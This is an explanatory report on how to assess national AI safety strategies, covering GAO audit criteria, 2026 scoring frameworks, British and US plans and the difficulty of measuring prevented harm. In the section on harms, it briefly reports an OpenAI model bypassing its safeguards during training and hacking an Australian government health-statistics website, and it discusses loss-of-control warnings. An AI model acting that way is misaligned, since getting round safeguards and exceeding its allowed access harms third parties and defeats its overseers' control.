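# How to judge a national AI safety strategy, and how fast its assumptions go out of date

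## What a national AI safety strategy is, and what it means to assess one

A national AI safety strategy is a government's stated plan, in one document or several, for reducing serious harm from frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI models, which can each serve many purposes, from conventional tools built for a specific task. A government that writes rules for a frontier model cannot list in advance what people will do with it.

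Auditors, legislatures and researchers who assess national AI safety strategies often disagree about what they are judging. Some of the disagreement is about AI, but much of it comes from treating separate questions as one.

### The harms and the institutes that test for them

Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the British government uses "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI. Rough adds that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Strategies for frontier AI deal mainly with misuse, accidents and loss of human control.

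Misuse means deliberately using a model to do damage, such as to break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of lawmakers that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Investigators had not yet determined who was behind it, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

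In an accident, nobody intends the damage. In September 2026, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Loss of control is the more extreme case, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two differ in degree, since the Australian intrusion was a lapse of control over one model, while warnings about loss of control concern systems that nobody could bring back under control. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that, on the current course, capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also wrote that no reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially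 more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

An AI safety or security institute is a state body that tests frontier models and researches their risks, usually without powers to regulate. The British institute was founded in 2023. It depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name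 used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The latest name fits a wider change of vocabulary. An executive order of September 2026 directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that, for now, the order gives the new term the same meaning that federal statute gives the old one. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so readers could misread the term in recent US documents.

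Developers agree to give government evaluators their models for testing before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that the evaluators can see what the underlying system can do. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

### What is and is not a strategy

A law creates duties and powers that courts can enforce, and a strategy decides what those powers should achieve. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have asked for a law, an AI Safety and Security Bill, under which a new regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and require independent checks of developers' safety claims. Two of the ten gaps they found in British safeguards illustrate the difference. One is the lack of statutory powers to access models, which Parliament could close with a clause in an Act.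 The other is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable and how much risk is too much. An Act could grant every power on the committee's list and still leave this undecided. The committee wants ministers to decide it, with the AI Security Institute supplying evidence and the regulator enforcing the result.

A budget shows how much a government means to spend. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, The Straits Times reported. To judge whether that was enough, a reader would also need to know what the money should buy, and by when.

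Companies also write their own plans, usually called safety frameworks. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these as accounts of how a company plans to manage severe risks from emerging capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. In Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to manage such risks and to be open with governments about them. A national strategy may rely heavily on these promises. But the Society for Computers & Law notes, in its account of the MPs' evidence, that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own systems meet them. The government therefore still has to decide what it will do when a company falls short.

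Statements of principle are the easiest to mistake for strategies, partly because governments mix the two. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept. One is that AI does what people want and that they can step in when it goes wrong. This principle is clear enough, but it doesn't specify who will act, how much money they will spend or when. The same press release also commits the AI Security Institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. That commitment belongs to a plan, because anyone can check by the day of the meeting whether the institute has met it.

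A list of actions becomes a strategy when it connects the actions to an end and gives reasons to think they will achieve it, so even a long list may fall short. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) describe the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps, and argue that the harder work of framing a comprehensive national strategy has received relatively little attention. They are concerned with national power more than safety, but the distinction between a list and a strategy applies to safety too.

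### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A plan is assessable if it is precise enough that an outsider could find that it has failed. It is sound if carrying it out would reduce the harm. An assessor can check whether the government has carried it out from records of posts filled, tests run and laws passed. To judge whether it has reduced harm, the assessor has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A plan can meet almost any combination of these four criteria and fail the others, as a few invented plans show.

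A national AI safety strategy can make promises that are easy to check and still target the wrong risk. Suppose a government commits its institute to testing chatbots for their ability to write fake election news, with 20 models tested by the end of 2027, 40 by the end of 2028, and every result published within 30 days. An outsider could check each of those promises, but if the serious damage in those years came from AI agents breaking into hospital networks, the tests would not address it.

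A sound policy can also have a vague published plan. A government's advisers might correctly identify engineered viruses as the main danger, and its officials might be quietly persuading every company that makes DNA to order to screen its customers. But if the published plan promises only to "strengthen resilience against AI-enabled biological threats", it is too vague for anyone outside the ministry to show that the policy had failed.

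Real documents contain plenty of wording like this. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of Australia's National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the government "continues to assess the suitability of existing laws". Taken alone, that commitment sets no deadline for the assessment, and no result would count as breaking it. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a policy works. A US executive order on frontier AI has national security officials build a classified test of cyber capabilities. Models that meet its classified threshold count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not publicly define, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The threshold may be exact and well chosen, but only officials with clearance can find out whether it works. There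 may be good reasons for that secrecy, since a public list of dangerous cyber skills would help attackers too.

A plan can also be precise and sound but never be carried out. For example, a plan might promise an institute 60 evaluators and a legal right of access to models by June 2028, but the finance ministry then pays for only 15 evaluators and the access bill never reaches a vote. Because the plan is assessable, anyone can see that it failed by comparing these results with what it promised.

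Failure is harder to spot when a government carries out its plan in full but the plan has no effect on harm. For example, a government might set up a hotline to which every developer in the country must report dangerous incidents within 24 hours. The government staffs it and opens it on time, and developers obey. When ministers approved the plan, all the leading models came from companies within reach of their law. Two years later, criminals are using a model that anyone can download, built by a foreign developer outside that law's reach.

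CAISI's recent history raises a similar worry in practice. It has completed the 40 evaluations, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to act on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. This is evidence that CAISI has little influence on official decisions, but its tests may have reduced harm in some other way. CAISI claims that its agreements lead developers to improve their products voluntarily, which would be a real effect. Transformer's best evidence against that claim is that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This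 is suggestive, though a developer could fix a fault without crediting whoever found it.

Finally, harm can fall even if a government never carries out its plan. For example, a government might promise to cut AI-enabled bank fraud by a third in two years and then do nothing. If banks bring in better identity checks to reduce their losses and fraud drops by 40 per cent, the government will have met its target even though it did nothing to cause the drop.

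For rare disasters, it may be impossible to tell within the life of a plan whether it has reduced harm. Suppose the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, and a good plan would halve it. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, without the plan, and 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, with it. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the plan works as if it does nothing. They are very weak evidence that the plan works or that the danger is imaginary.

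Assessability is not necessarily the most valuable of the four properties, since a vague plan that prevents a disaster is better than an exact one that does not. It matters because it lets other people check what a strategy commits to. Experts disagree about the risks, as Rough notes, so they will also disagree about whether a strategy is sound. But they can still agree on whether it contains a target, a date and a responsible official.

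### Why one document is seldom enough

An assessor also has to decide what to read, which is awkward for the British measures of autumn 2026 because they came out separately. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced a suite of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In a speech the same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, referred to a Government Cyber Action Plan already published and a National Cyber Action Plan still to come, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. The money followed in the Budget, and the four guardrails came at the end of November. An assessment of British strategy based on only one of these would depend on which one the assessor picked.

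*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) argues for reading a country's documents as one set, which it calls a portfolio, because the documents do different jobs. A statute may create a duty and leave the details to later rules. Voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's, may describe good practice in far more detail than a statute but carry no penalty for ignoring it. Mandates and budgets determine whether a government can carry out any of it. Comparing only the best-known document from each country therefore hides both strengths and gaps.

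They also require the assessor to fix a cutoff date and list every official document in force or adopted by then before judging any of them. Otherwise, an assessor who disliked a weak result could look for another, more favourable document, or might combine documents that were never in force together. In the United States, for example, President Biden's order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, was revoked in January 2025, and the AI Action Plan appeared that July. Crediting the country with both would describe a policy that never existed. By the same rule, Britain's National Cyber Action Plan doesn't count until the government publishes it.

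A reader can discover the gaps between a government's speeches, budgets and half-finished plans only by comparing them. Read separately, each may look adequate, and ministers can always point to whichever one is going well. One objection is that this method flatters governments by treating the documents as if somebody had designed them to fit together, but it also reveals where nobody did. Britain appears to be an example. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates its regulation.

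The choice of which documents count as part of the strategy still affects the result. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude laws made below national level unless the assessor declares a wider scope, which matters a great deal in the United States, where the states make many of the binding rules. The set of documents they use also covers innovation and economic policy, which is far more than a safety strategy needs. However many documents an assessor collects, they are evidence only of what a government has undertaken to do. An assessor can use them to determine whether a plan is assessable and to help judge whether it is sound, but needs evidence from outside the documents to judge whether the plan has been carried out and has reduced harm.

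Even when the documents are fixed at a date, circumstances keep changing. The invented hotline was a sound plan when ministers approved it but useless two years later, although its text had not changed, because one of its planning assumptions was no longer true. Planning assumptions are the claims about the present or future that must be true for a plan to work. In frontier AI, they can become false quickly. An assessment of any national AI safety strategy should therefore establish what makes the strategy assessable and how long its assumptions hold.

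## The tests auditors and researchers apply

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. In February 2004 it reported to a House subcommittee on seven strategies that the Bush administration had published or updated after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The subcommittee wanted to know what an effective national strategy should contain, and whether these seven contained it. GAO found no agreed standard. Statutes prescribed the contents of only two of the seven, and their requirements differed. GAO therefore wrote its own list in *Combating Terrorism* (2004), which sets out six "desirable characteristics" for any national strategy, each with elements an auditor can look for in the text.

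### The six characteristics and the three grades

| Desirable characteristic | Elements |
|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Statement of purpose; comparison with other national strategies; major functions or activities covered; guiding principles or theories; what prompted the strategy; how officials produced it; definitions of key terms |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problems, their causes and their setting; analysis of threats and vulnerabilities; quality of the available data, including unknowns |
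| Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures | Desired end-state; hierarchy of goals and objectives; specific activities; priorities, milestones and outcome-related measures; specific performance measures; process for monitoring and reporting progress; limitations of the indicators |
| Resources, investments and risk management | Resources and investments needed; their types, such as money, staff and technology; their sources; economic principles, such as weighing benefits against costs; ways to allocate resources, such as grants; mandates and incentives; fiscal discipline; links to the budget; principles of risk management |
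| Organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Roles of specific agencies; roles of state, local, private and international bodies; who leads, supports or partners; framework for accountability and oversight; possible changes to the current structure; processes for coordination; how to resolve conflicts |
| Integration and implementation | Links to other national strategies; links to the plans of the bodies that will do the work; details of specific federal, state, local or private plans; guidance on implementation; details of supporting plans, such as staffing |

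The order follows a plan from conception to implementation. GAO compiled the list from statutes, management guidance, its own past reports and the work of three national commissions and several research organisations. It kept the features that came up most often and had support in law or official guidance. The list therefore summarises what lawmakers and experienced planners ask for. GAO did not check whether strategies with these features had worked better than those without them, and it described the list as a first effort that might evolve.

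GAO then gave each strategy one of three grades on each characteristic. A strategy "addresses" a characteristic if it explicitly cites all the elements, even without much detail, and "partially addresses" it if it cites some of them. A strategy "does not address" a characteristic if it cites none of the elements, or if its references are too vague or general. Members of the audit team checked one another's grades, and GAO staff who knew the strategies from earlier work checked the summary.

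The middle grade covers a wide range. A strategy with one of the seven elements under goals gets the same grade as a strategy with six, as GAO acknowledged. The top grade is easier to earn than it looks, because a strategy can cite every element under resources without giving any figures. GAO presented the elements as examples, so anyone who borrows the test has to settle on a list before grading. Otherwise two assessors could apply the "all elements" rule to different lists.

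### How seven US strategies scored

All seven strategies got the middle grade on goals. They all had goals and activities but generally lacked priorities, milestones or performance measures. The National Strategy for Homeland Security, one of the two best overall, had three goals and six objectives, with 5 to 12 activities under each objective. But for measurement, it relied on a promise that every department would create benchmarks later. The National Money Laundering Strategy set a few deadlines, such as April 2003 for a study of how terrorists could use the internet to raise money. But it listed more priorities than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time and did not rank them.

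Of the seven strategies, four partially addressed resources and three did not address them at all. None included an estimate of what it would cost to implement, in total or for any single goal. Federal agencies had about $52.7 billion in budget authority for combating terrorism in fiscal year 2004, but a member of Congress couldn't use the strategies to work out what that money was supposed to achieve or whether it was enough.

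The National Security Strategy failed five of the six characteristics and only partially addressed the sixth, goals. It did not state its purpose or scope, and it often assigned tasks to "the United States" instead of a particular agency. The strategy on weapons of mass destruction failed three characteristics. The strategies did best on problem definition, where four earned the top grade, but none earned it for integration and implementation.

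GAO thought it appropriate for the National Security Strategy to contain fewer specifics than a plan for protecting infrastructure, because it sits above the other six strategies. GAO therefore did not conclude that it was the worst of the seven. It still wanted every strategy to address each characteristic in some form.

### Nine Defense Department documents on AI

In 2022 GAO applied a similar test to the Defense Department's AI plans, after the House Armed Services Committee called for a review. The plans are for adopting AI in the armed forces and are not national AI safety strategies, but they show how AI planning documents fare under audit. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses ten characteristics instead of six. Seven come from GAO's other work on strategies, and three (ethical values, workforce and risk) come from federal standards for internal control. One of the ten, "key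 external factors", is not a separate item in the 2004 list. It covers things outside the organisation's control that could stop it reaching its goals, such as economic or technological change.

GAO graded nine documents, including the Defense Department's data strategy, its AI education strategy and the plans of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps.

| Characteristic, from best covered to worst | Fully included | Partially included | Not included |
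|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Workforce | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Mission | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Roles and coordination | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethical values | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem, scope and methodology | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Activities, milestones and measures | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Resources | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Key external factors | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The documents earned the top grade in 31 of 36 cases across mission, goals, ethics and workforce. They earned it in only 1 of 36 cases across milestones and measures, resources, external factors and risk, the categories that cover what the department would need to reach its goals and what could go wrong.

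GAO graded the department's main AI strategy, from 2018, separately. That strategy fully included four characteristics and partially included the other six. It discussed one external factor, rivals' military use of AI, but left out others that GAO considered relevant, such as technological challenges. External factors matter more for AI than for most subjects, because that is where readers would learn that a plan depends on the technology behaving in a certain way. Six of the nine documents didn't discuss external factors at all, so readers couldn't see what planning assumptions, if any, they made.

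Officials gave GAO several reasons for the gaps. An Army official said performance measures usually go into the orders that carry out a strategy. Marine Corps officials thought their AI work was too immature for milestones. A Navy official said the service had fielded too few AI systems to have the data for assessing risk. These explanations are reasonable, but the Navy's plan could still state that the risk is unknown and name the data needed to assess it, and the 2004 list has an element for this. A simpler cause, according to GAO, was that the department had never told the services to include the missing elements.

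By August 2026 the Defense Department had carried out six of the seven recommendations in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The remaining one was to finish guidance on who does what when parts of the department work together on AI, which officials expected to complete by April 2027, five years after the report. Seven of the nine documents had received full marks for roles and responsibilities in 2022, but those marks were for each document's own account and did not measure whether the department had settled roles across its organisations.

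### Two research methods from 2026

Researchers have since designed tests for AI policy itself. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose rule about fixing a set of documents at a cutoff date appeared in the previous section, built a scoring system for seven countries and the European Union, with a cutoff of 15 August 2026. It has 25 criteria in five categories:

- AI risk governance and safety
- effectiveness and feasibility
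- comprehensiveness and scope
- user rights, protection and agency
- socioeconomic impact and innovation

The framework divides each criterion into smaller questions, and assessors score each question from 1 to 5. A 1 means a defined search found no relevant provision, and a 2 means the government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment. A 3 means the provision is concrete but incomplete, a 4 means it is clear, and a 5 means it also specifies who acts and how. If there is too little evidence to tell whether a provision exists, the assessor marks the question "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. GAO's three grades have no equivalent to "not scorable", which matters for governments that keep some of their plans secret or publish them in a language the assessor can't read.

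Each category counts for 20 per cent of the total, and the criteria within a category share its weight equally, so the total can hide a serious weakness. Measurability, the criterion that asks for a baseline, an indicator, a reporting period and a body to collect the results, is one of six in its category and counts for one-thirtieth of the total. Suppose a government has no means of tracking its progress and scores 1 on measurability, but scores 4 on everything else. Its total is 4 − 3 × 1/30, or 3.9, only a tenth of a point below a perfect 4 on every criterion. The paper recommends reading the category and criterion scores before the total, which is essential for judging whether a plan can be assessed.

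So far the method has produced very few scores. The paper works through only one question, on legal force. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5 because they are binding legislation, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get a 2 because it is voluntary. These scores don't show which policy is better. The rest of the comparison is descriptive: for example, the EU and South Korea build their policies around comprehensive statutes, while the United States spreads federal policy across executive action and existing agencies. The paper leaves the scoring of whole countries to future work, in which several assessors would score independently and record their scores before discussing them.

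The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI, outside military uses. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work. The report puts each country in a tier on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. Tiers S and A mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

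| Dimension | Share of assessments in tier S or A | Most widespread arrangement | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources, willingness to govern and capacity to implement (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI assets and auditing their activity (6) |
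| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border notification and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reporting (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5) |
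| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply-chain and open-source governance (5) |

Countries are best at making rules and joining international bodies, and worst at controlling how models are deployed and learning from incidents. Even in the strongest dimension, arrangements for resources and the capacity to implement are the rarest. GAO found much the same gap in 2004 and 2022, although it was grading documents and the World Internet Conference was grading countries. A country could do well on most of the 22 indicators without having a national strategy.

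The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones. Three countries are too few to support conclusions about poorer countries in general. The researchers also warn against reading the results as a ranking. The contributors include companies that develop AI, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, so the assessment is not independent in the way a GAO audit is.

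### Scoring an invented strategy

A short example shows how much judgement these methods require. Suppose a government publishes the following plan:

> In March 2027 the cabinet decided to protect hospitals from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Criminals are using frontier models to find flaws in hospital software faster than hospitals can repair them. By December 2028, hospitals will repair critical flaws in seven days on average, down from 30 days in 2026. The AI Safety Institute will test how well new frontier models can find these flaws, and the health ministry will warn hospitals about the results. The government will provide the necessary funding. This plan supports the National Cyber Strategy by reducing risks in the health sector.

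The plan partially addresses the *purpose, scope and methodology* characteristic. It states its purpose, identifies the event that prompted it and lists its main activities, but it doesn't define "frontier models" or explain how officials produced the plan.

*Problem definition and risk assessment.* The strategy identifies a problem and a cause, but it doesn't analyze which hospitals are most vulnerable or discuss the quality of the data, so the rating here is also "partially addresses".

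*Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures.* The plan has a complete performance measure, with a starting value of 30 days, a target of seven days and a date. It has no hierarchy of objectives, no process for reporting progress and no discussion of the measure's limitations. The plan again receives "partially addresses", the same grade the National Security Strategy got for goals without measures.

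*Resources, investments and risk management.* The only relevant text in the plan is a promise of "necessary funding". Under GAO's rule, a reference this general does not count, so the plan does not address resources.

*Organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination.* The plan partially addresses this characteristic. Two bodies have clear tasks, but the plan puts neither in charge, and it has no instructions for hospitals that disagree with a warning.

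*Integration and implementation.* The last sentence links the plan to another strategy and gives a reason, but the plan contains no guidance on implementation. GAO gave partial credit in 2004 to strategies that discussed how they complemented others, so "partially addresses" seems right. A stricter assessor could call one sentence too vague and give the lowest grade.

On GAO's scale, the plan gets five middle grades and one failure. On the five-point scale devised by Prabhakar and colleagues, the funding promise would probably get a 2, because it acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment. The repair target would probably get a 3 for measurability, because it has an objective, a baseline and an indicator but no reporting period and no body to collect the data. The five-point scale therefore separates the plan's best sentence from weaker ones that would get the same middle grade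 from GAO.

Suppose the government revises the plan, replacing the seven-day target with a promise to "develop ambitious outcome measures". It also adds pages about sources of funding, economic principles and oversight, touching on every element in GAO's list without committing to any figures. Under a literal reading of the grades, the revised plan could earn top marks for resources and roles, and do no worse than before on goals. But outsiders could no longer tell whether the plan had failed. Under the original, they could have seen that it had failed if hospitals were still taking 12 days on average at the end of 2028.

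### The paperwork objection

Critics of this kind of scoring can therefore argue that it rewards complete paperwork. GAO's follow-up on its own recommendations offers some evidence for this. In 2022, GAO asked the Defense Department for guidance that included key performance indicators for AI. In its 2023 strategy, the department promised to establish indicators, and guidance in 2024 described a process for developing and assessing them. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation, although the process, which may well lead to good indicators, does not itself measure performance.

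Prabhakar and colleagues largely concede that their method favours whatever governments write down. It could therefore underrate an agency that works well without detailed published rules, or overrate a carefully drafted law that officials barely enforce.

A related complaint is that scoring penalises high-level plans for omitting details that belong elsewhere. The Army official's remark about orders is an example. GAO also noted in 2004 that two presidential directives from December 2003 had supplied some of the priorities, milestones and responsibilities missing from the strategies. An assessor can resolve most of this complaint by reading a government's documents as a set, as long as the details exist and the assessor can find them. If the Army's measures are in an order, the assessor can mark down the strategy for omitting them without marking down the Army as a whole.

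Secret plans are harder to judge. The public strategy on weapons of mass destruction outlined only a few specific responsibilities. GAO knew that the classified version contained more but could not discuss it in public testimony. A reader with only the public version would have underestimated how much the government had decided. GAO said a public version can still describe a classified risk analysis in broad terms. A government could likewise disclose that it tests frontier AI models for the ability to attack power grids, and say who runs the tests and how often, without publishing the tests.

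GAO's auditors read classified material for the 2022 review, including the Defense Department's main AI strategy and a Navy plan marked secret. They still found no document that fully described resources, external factors or risk, so secrecy doesn't explain the gaps in the department's documents. An auditor with clearance can hold officials to a secret plan even when the public can't, but only if the plan contains commitments that can be checked.

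These scores measure accountability, not merit, and that is the best reply to the paperwork objection. GAO wanted its characteristics to help officials decide where to put resources and to help Congress hold them to account. It expected a strategy's ultimate value to become clear only through implementation. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise don't claim that a high score leads to better enforcement or less harm, and they leave comparing scores with outcomes to later research. The National Security Strategy could therefore have been wise despite its low score, which meant that Congress would struggle to show whether the administration had done what it set out to do.

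This reply works only if the scores measure accountability, and the revised hospital plan suggests that they can fail at that too. An assessor can reduce the problem by giving more weight to a specific performance measure, a named agency and a cost, because these elements could expose a failure. A plan with only those three would get three middle grades and three failing ones from GAO, but an outsider could still find out whether the agency had met its target and what it had spent.

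## Goals and performance measures

A performance measure can track inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are the resources a plan uses, such as money, staff and computing time. Outputs are what a government produces with those resources, such as reports and tests. Outcomes are the changes in the world that the government wants those outputs to cause.

Suppose a safety institute hires 15 evaluators, who test 12 new models in a year. One model gives clear instructions for making a nerve agent, and its developer fixes the fault before release. The evaluators are an input, the tests are an output, and the repair is an early outcome. The public cares about a later outcome, that fewer people are able to poison a crowd. Each step can fail to lead to the next, since the developer could ignore the finding, or an attacker could get the same instructions from another company's model. Later steps are also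 harder to measure. Payroll records show how many evaluators the institute hired, and a second test can show whether the repair worked, but no record shows how many poisonings the repair prevented.

In May 2026 GAO published a method for assessing US competitiveness in AI, in which analysts choose the outcomes they care about before they look for indicators. The same order makes sense for safety, because officials who start from the data they already have will mostly find counts of their own outputs.

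### Why prevented harm is hard to measure

Because the worst harms are rare, a few years without one are weak evidence that a strategy works. If a hypothetical plan halved a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, five years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of its effect. Strong evidence, such as a record 20 times as likely under a working plan as under a useless one, would take about 295 years without a catastrophe, since (0.99/0.98)²⁹⁵ is about 20.

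Officials cannot count prevented harm directly. If a company that makes DNA to order refuses a suspicious request, the customer may have been a terrorist or a student who filled in the form badly. A terrorist might then have bought the same sequence elsewhere. Officials can count refusals, but whether a refusal prevented any harm depends on what would have happened without it.

Assessors can partly avoid this problem by counting smaller, more frequent harms. If AI-enabled break-ins at hospitals fall from 40 a year to 20, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But the official count also depends on what share of break-ins hospitals report. Suppose hospitals suffer 40 break-ins one year and report half of them, then suffer 30 the next year and report 80 per cent. The official figure rises from 20 to 24 while the real one falls by a quarter. Some incidents also come to light late, as the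 intrusion into the Australian health-statistics website did. And a fall in ordinary break-ins is little evidence about the risk from engineered viruses, which has different causes.

A government can also test the barriers directly. Officials could place 100 disguised orders for dangerous DNA sequences and count how many are shipped. If 40 orders get through in 2026 and five in 2028, screening has improved. This test doesn't measure how many real attackers there are, or how many of them gave up. For common harms, a government can also compare groups. For example, it could warn half its hospitals about software flaws three months before the others, then compare the number of computer break-ins. Nobody can run that comparison for a catastrophe that would affect everyone at once.

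A safety plan therefore has to rely heavily on measures of outputs and early outcomes. That is reasonable if the plan explains why those outputs and outcomes should reduce harm, and if outsiders can check the numbers.

### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and oversees the implementation, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in January 2026. Safety is a minor part of the plan. In the copy of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, seven headings bear directly on it:

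- interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems
- evaluations
- cybersecurity of critical infrastructure
- secure design
- incident response
- national security risks in frontier models
- biosecurity

These headings contain 23 of the plan's 103 recommendations. One of the 23 appears word for word under both national security risks and biosecurity, and the total is 103 only if both copies are counted.

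Critics complained early on that nobody could hold the Trump administration to its AI Action Plan. Montgomery and Siskind (2025), in *White House’s AI Action Plan Fails to Say Who Will Do the Work*, called the plan vague, contradictory and partly at odds with reality. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* found that many provisions lacked clear timelines, responsible agencies and routes to funding. Whitford (2025), a reporter for the news service MLex, contrasted the plan with the executive orders of Trump's first term, which had firm deadlines.

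The complaint about agencies is only partly fair. Of the 23 safety recommendations, 20 name at least one federal body. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, leads on a new centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Other assignments involve too many bodies to be much use. Three bodies lead on sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and coordinate with four more, so each could blame the others if nothing happened. Three safety recommendations name no federal body, including one that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Outside safety, the four recommendations on the electricity grid don't name an agency either.

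The critics are right about deadlines and measures. None of the recommendations has a completion date or a numerical target. The closest is a commitment for CAISI, the federal testing body, to convene meetings on evaluation "at least twice per year". The most important recommendation for frontier AI is that CAISI should lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It doesn't specify how many systems to evaluate, how long before release to evaluate them, or what should happen when a test goes badly.

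Some of the missing detail is in other documents. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the accompanying executive orders contain specific targets, actors and timelines for parts of the plan. But the three orders that Trump issued the same day as the plan concern ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centres. They don't provide the missing detail on frontier testing or biosecurity.

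### The count after one year

If a strategy sets no dates or targets, an outsider can only check whether the government has done what each recommendation describes. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) does this, using evidence that was public on 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 | 7% |
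| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

In the first row, "complete" means only that an agency has produced the administrative output the recommendation called for. Most of the evidence behind the whole table is guidance, requests for information, task forces, funding announcements and similar paperwork. The Wilson Center found much less evidence that agencies had trained workers, improved procurement or brought infrastructure online. For example, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages.

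From the same table, an official could claim progress on 70 of the 103 recommendations, and a critic could answer that the administration had finished only seven. Counting rules also vary. When Stanford HAI assessed President Biden's executive order on AI after 90 days, it marked a requirement as implemented only if there was public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, reports that the British government, by its own count, had met 38 of the 50 commitments in a separate plan for AI and economic growth after a year. The commitments, the tests for completion and the people counting were all different, so these totals don't show that Britain was ten times as effective as the United States. Davé also points out that Britain had met only half of its recommendations on regulation, which the overall total doesn't show.

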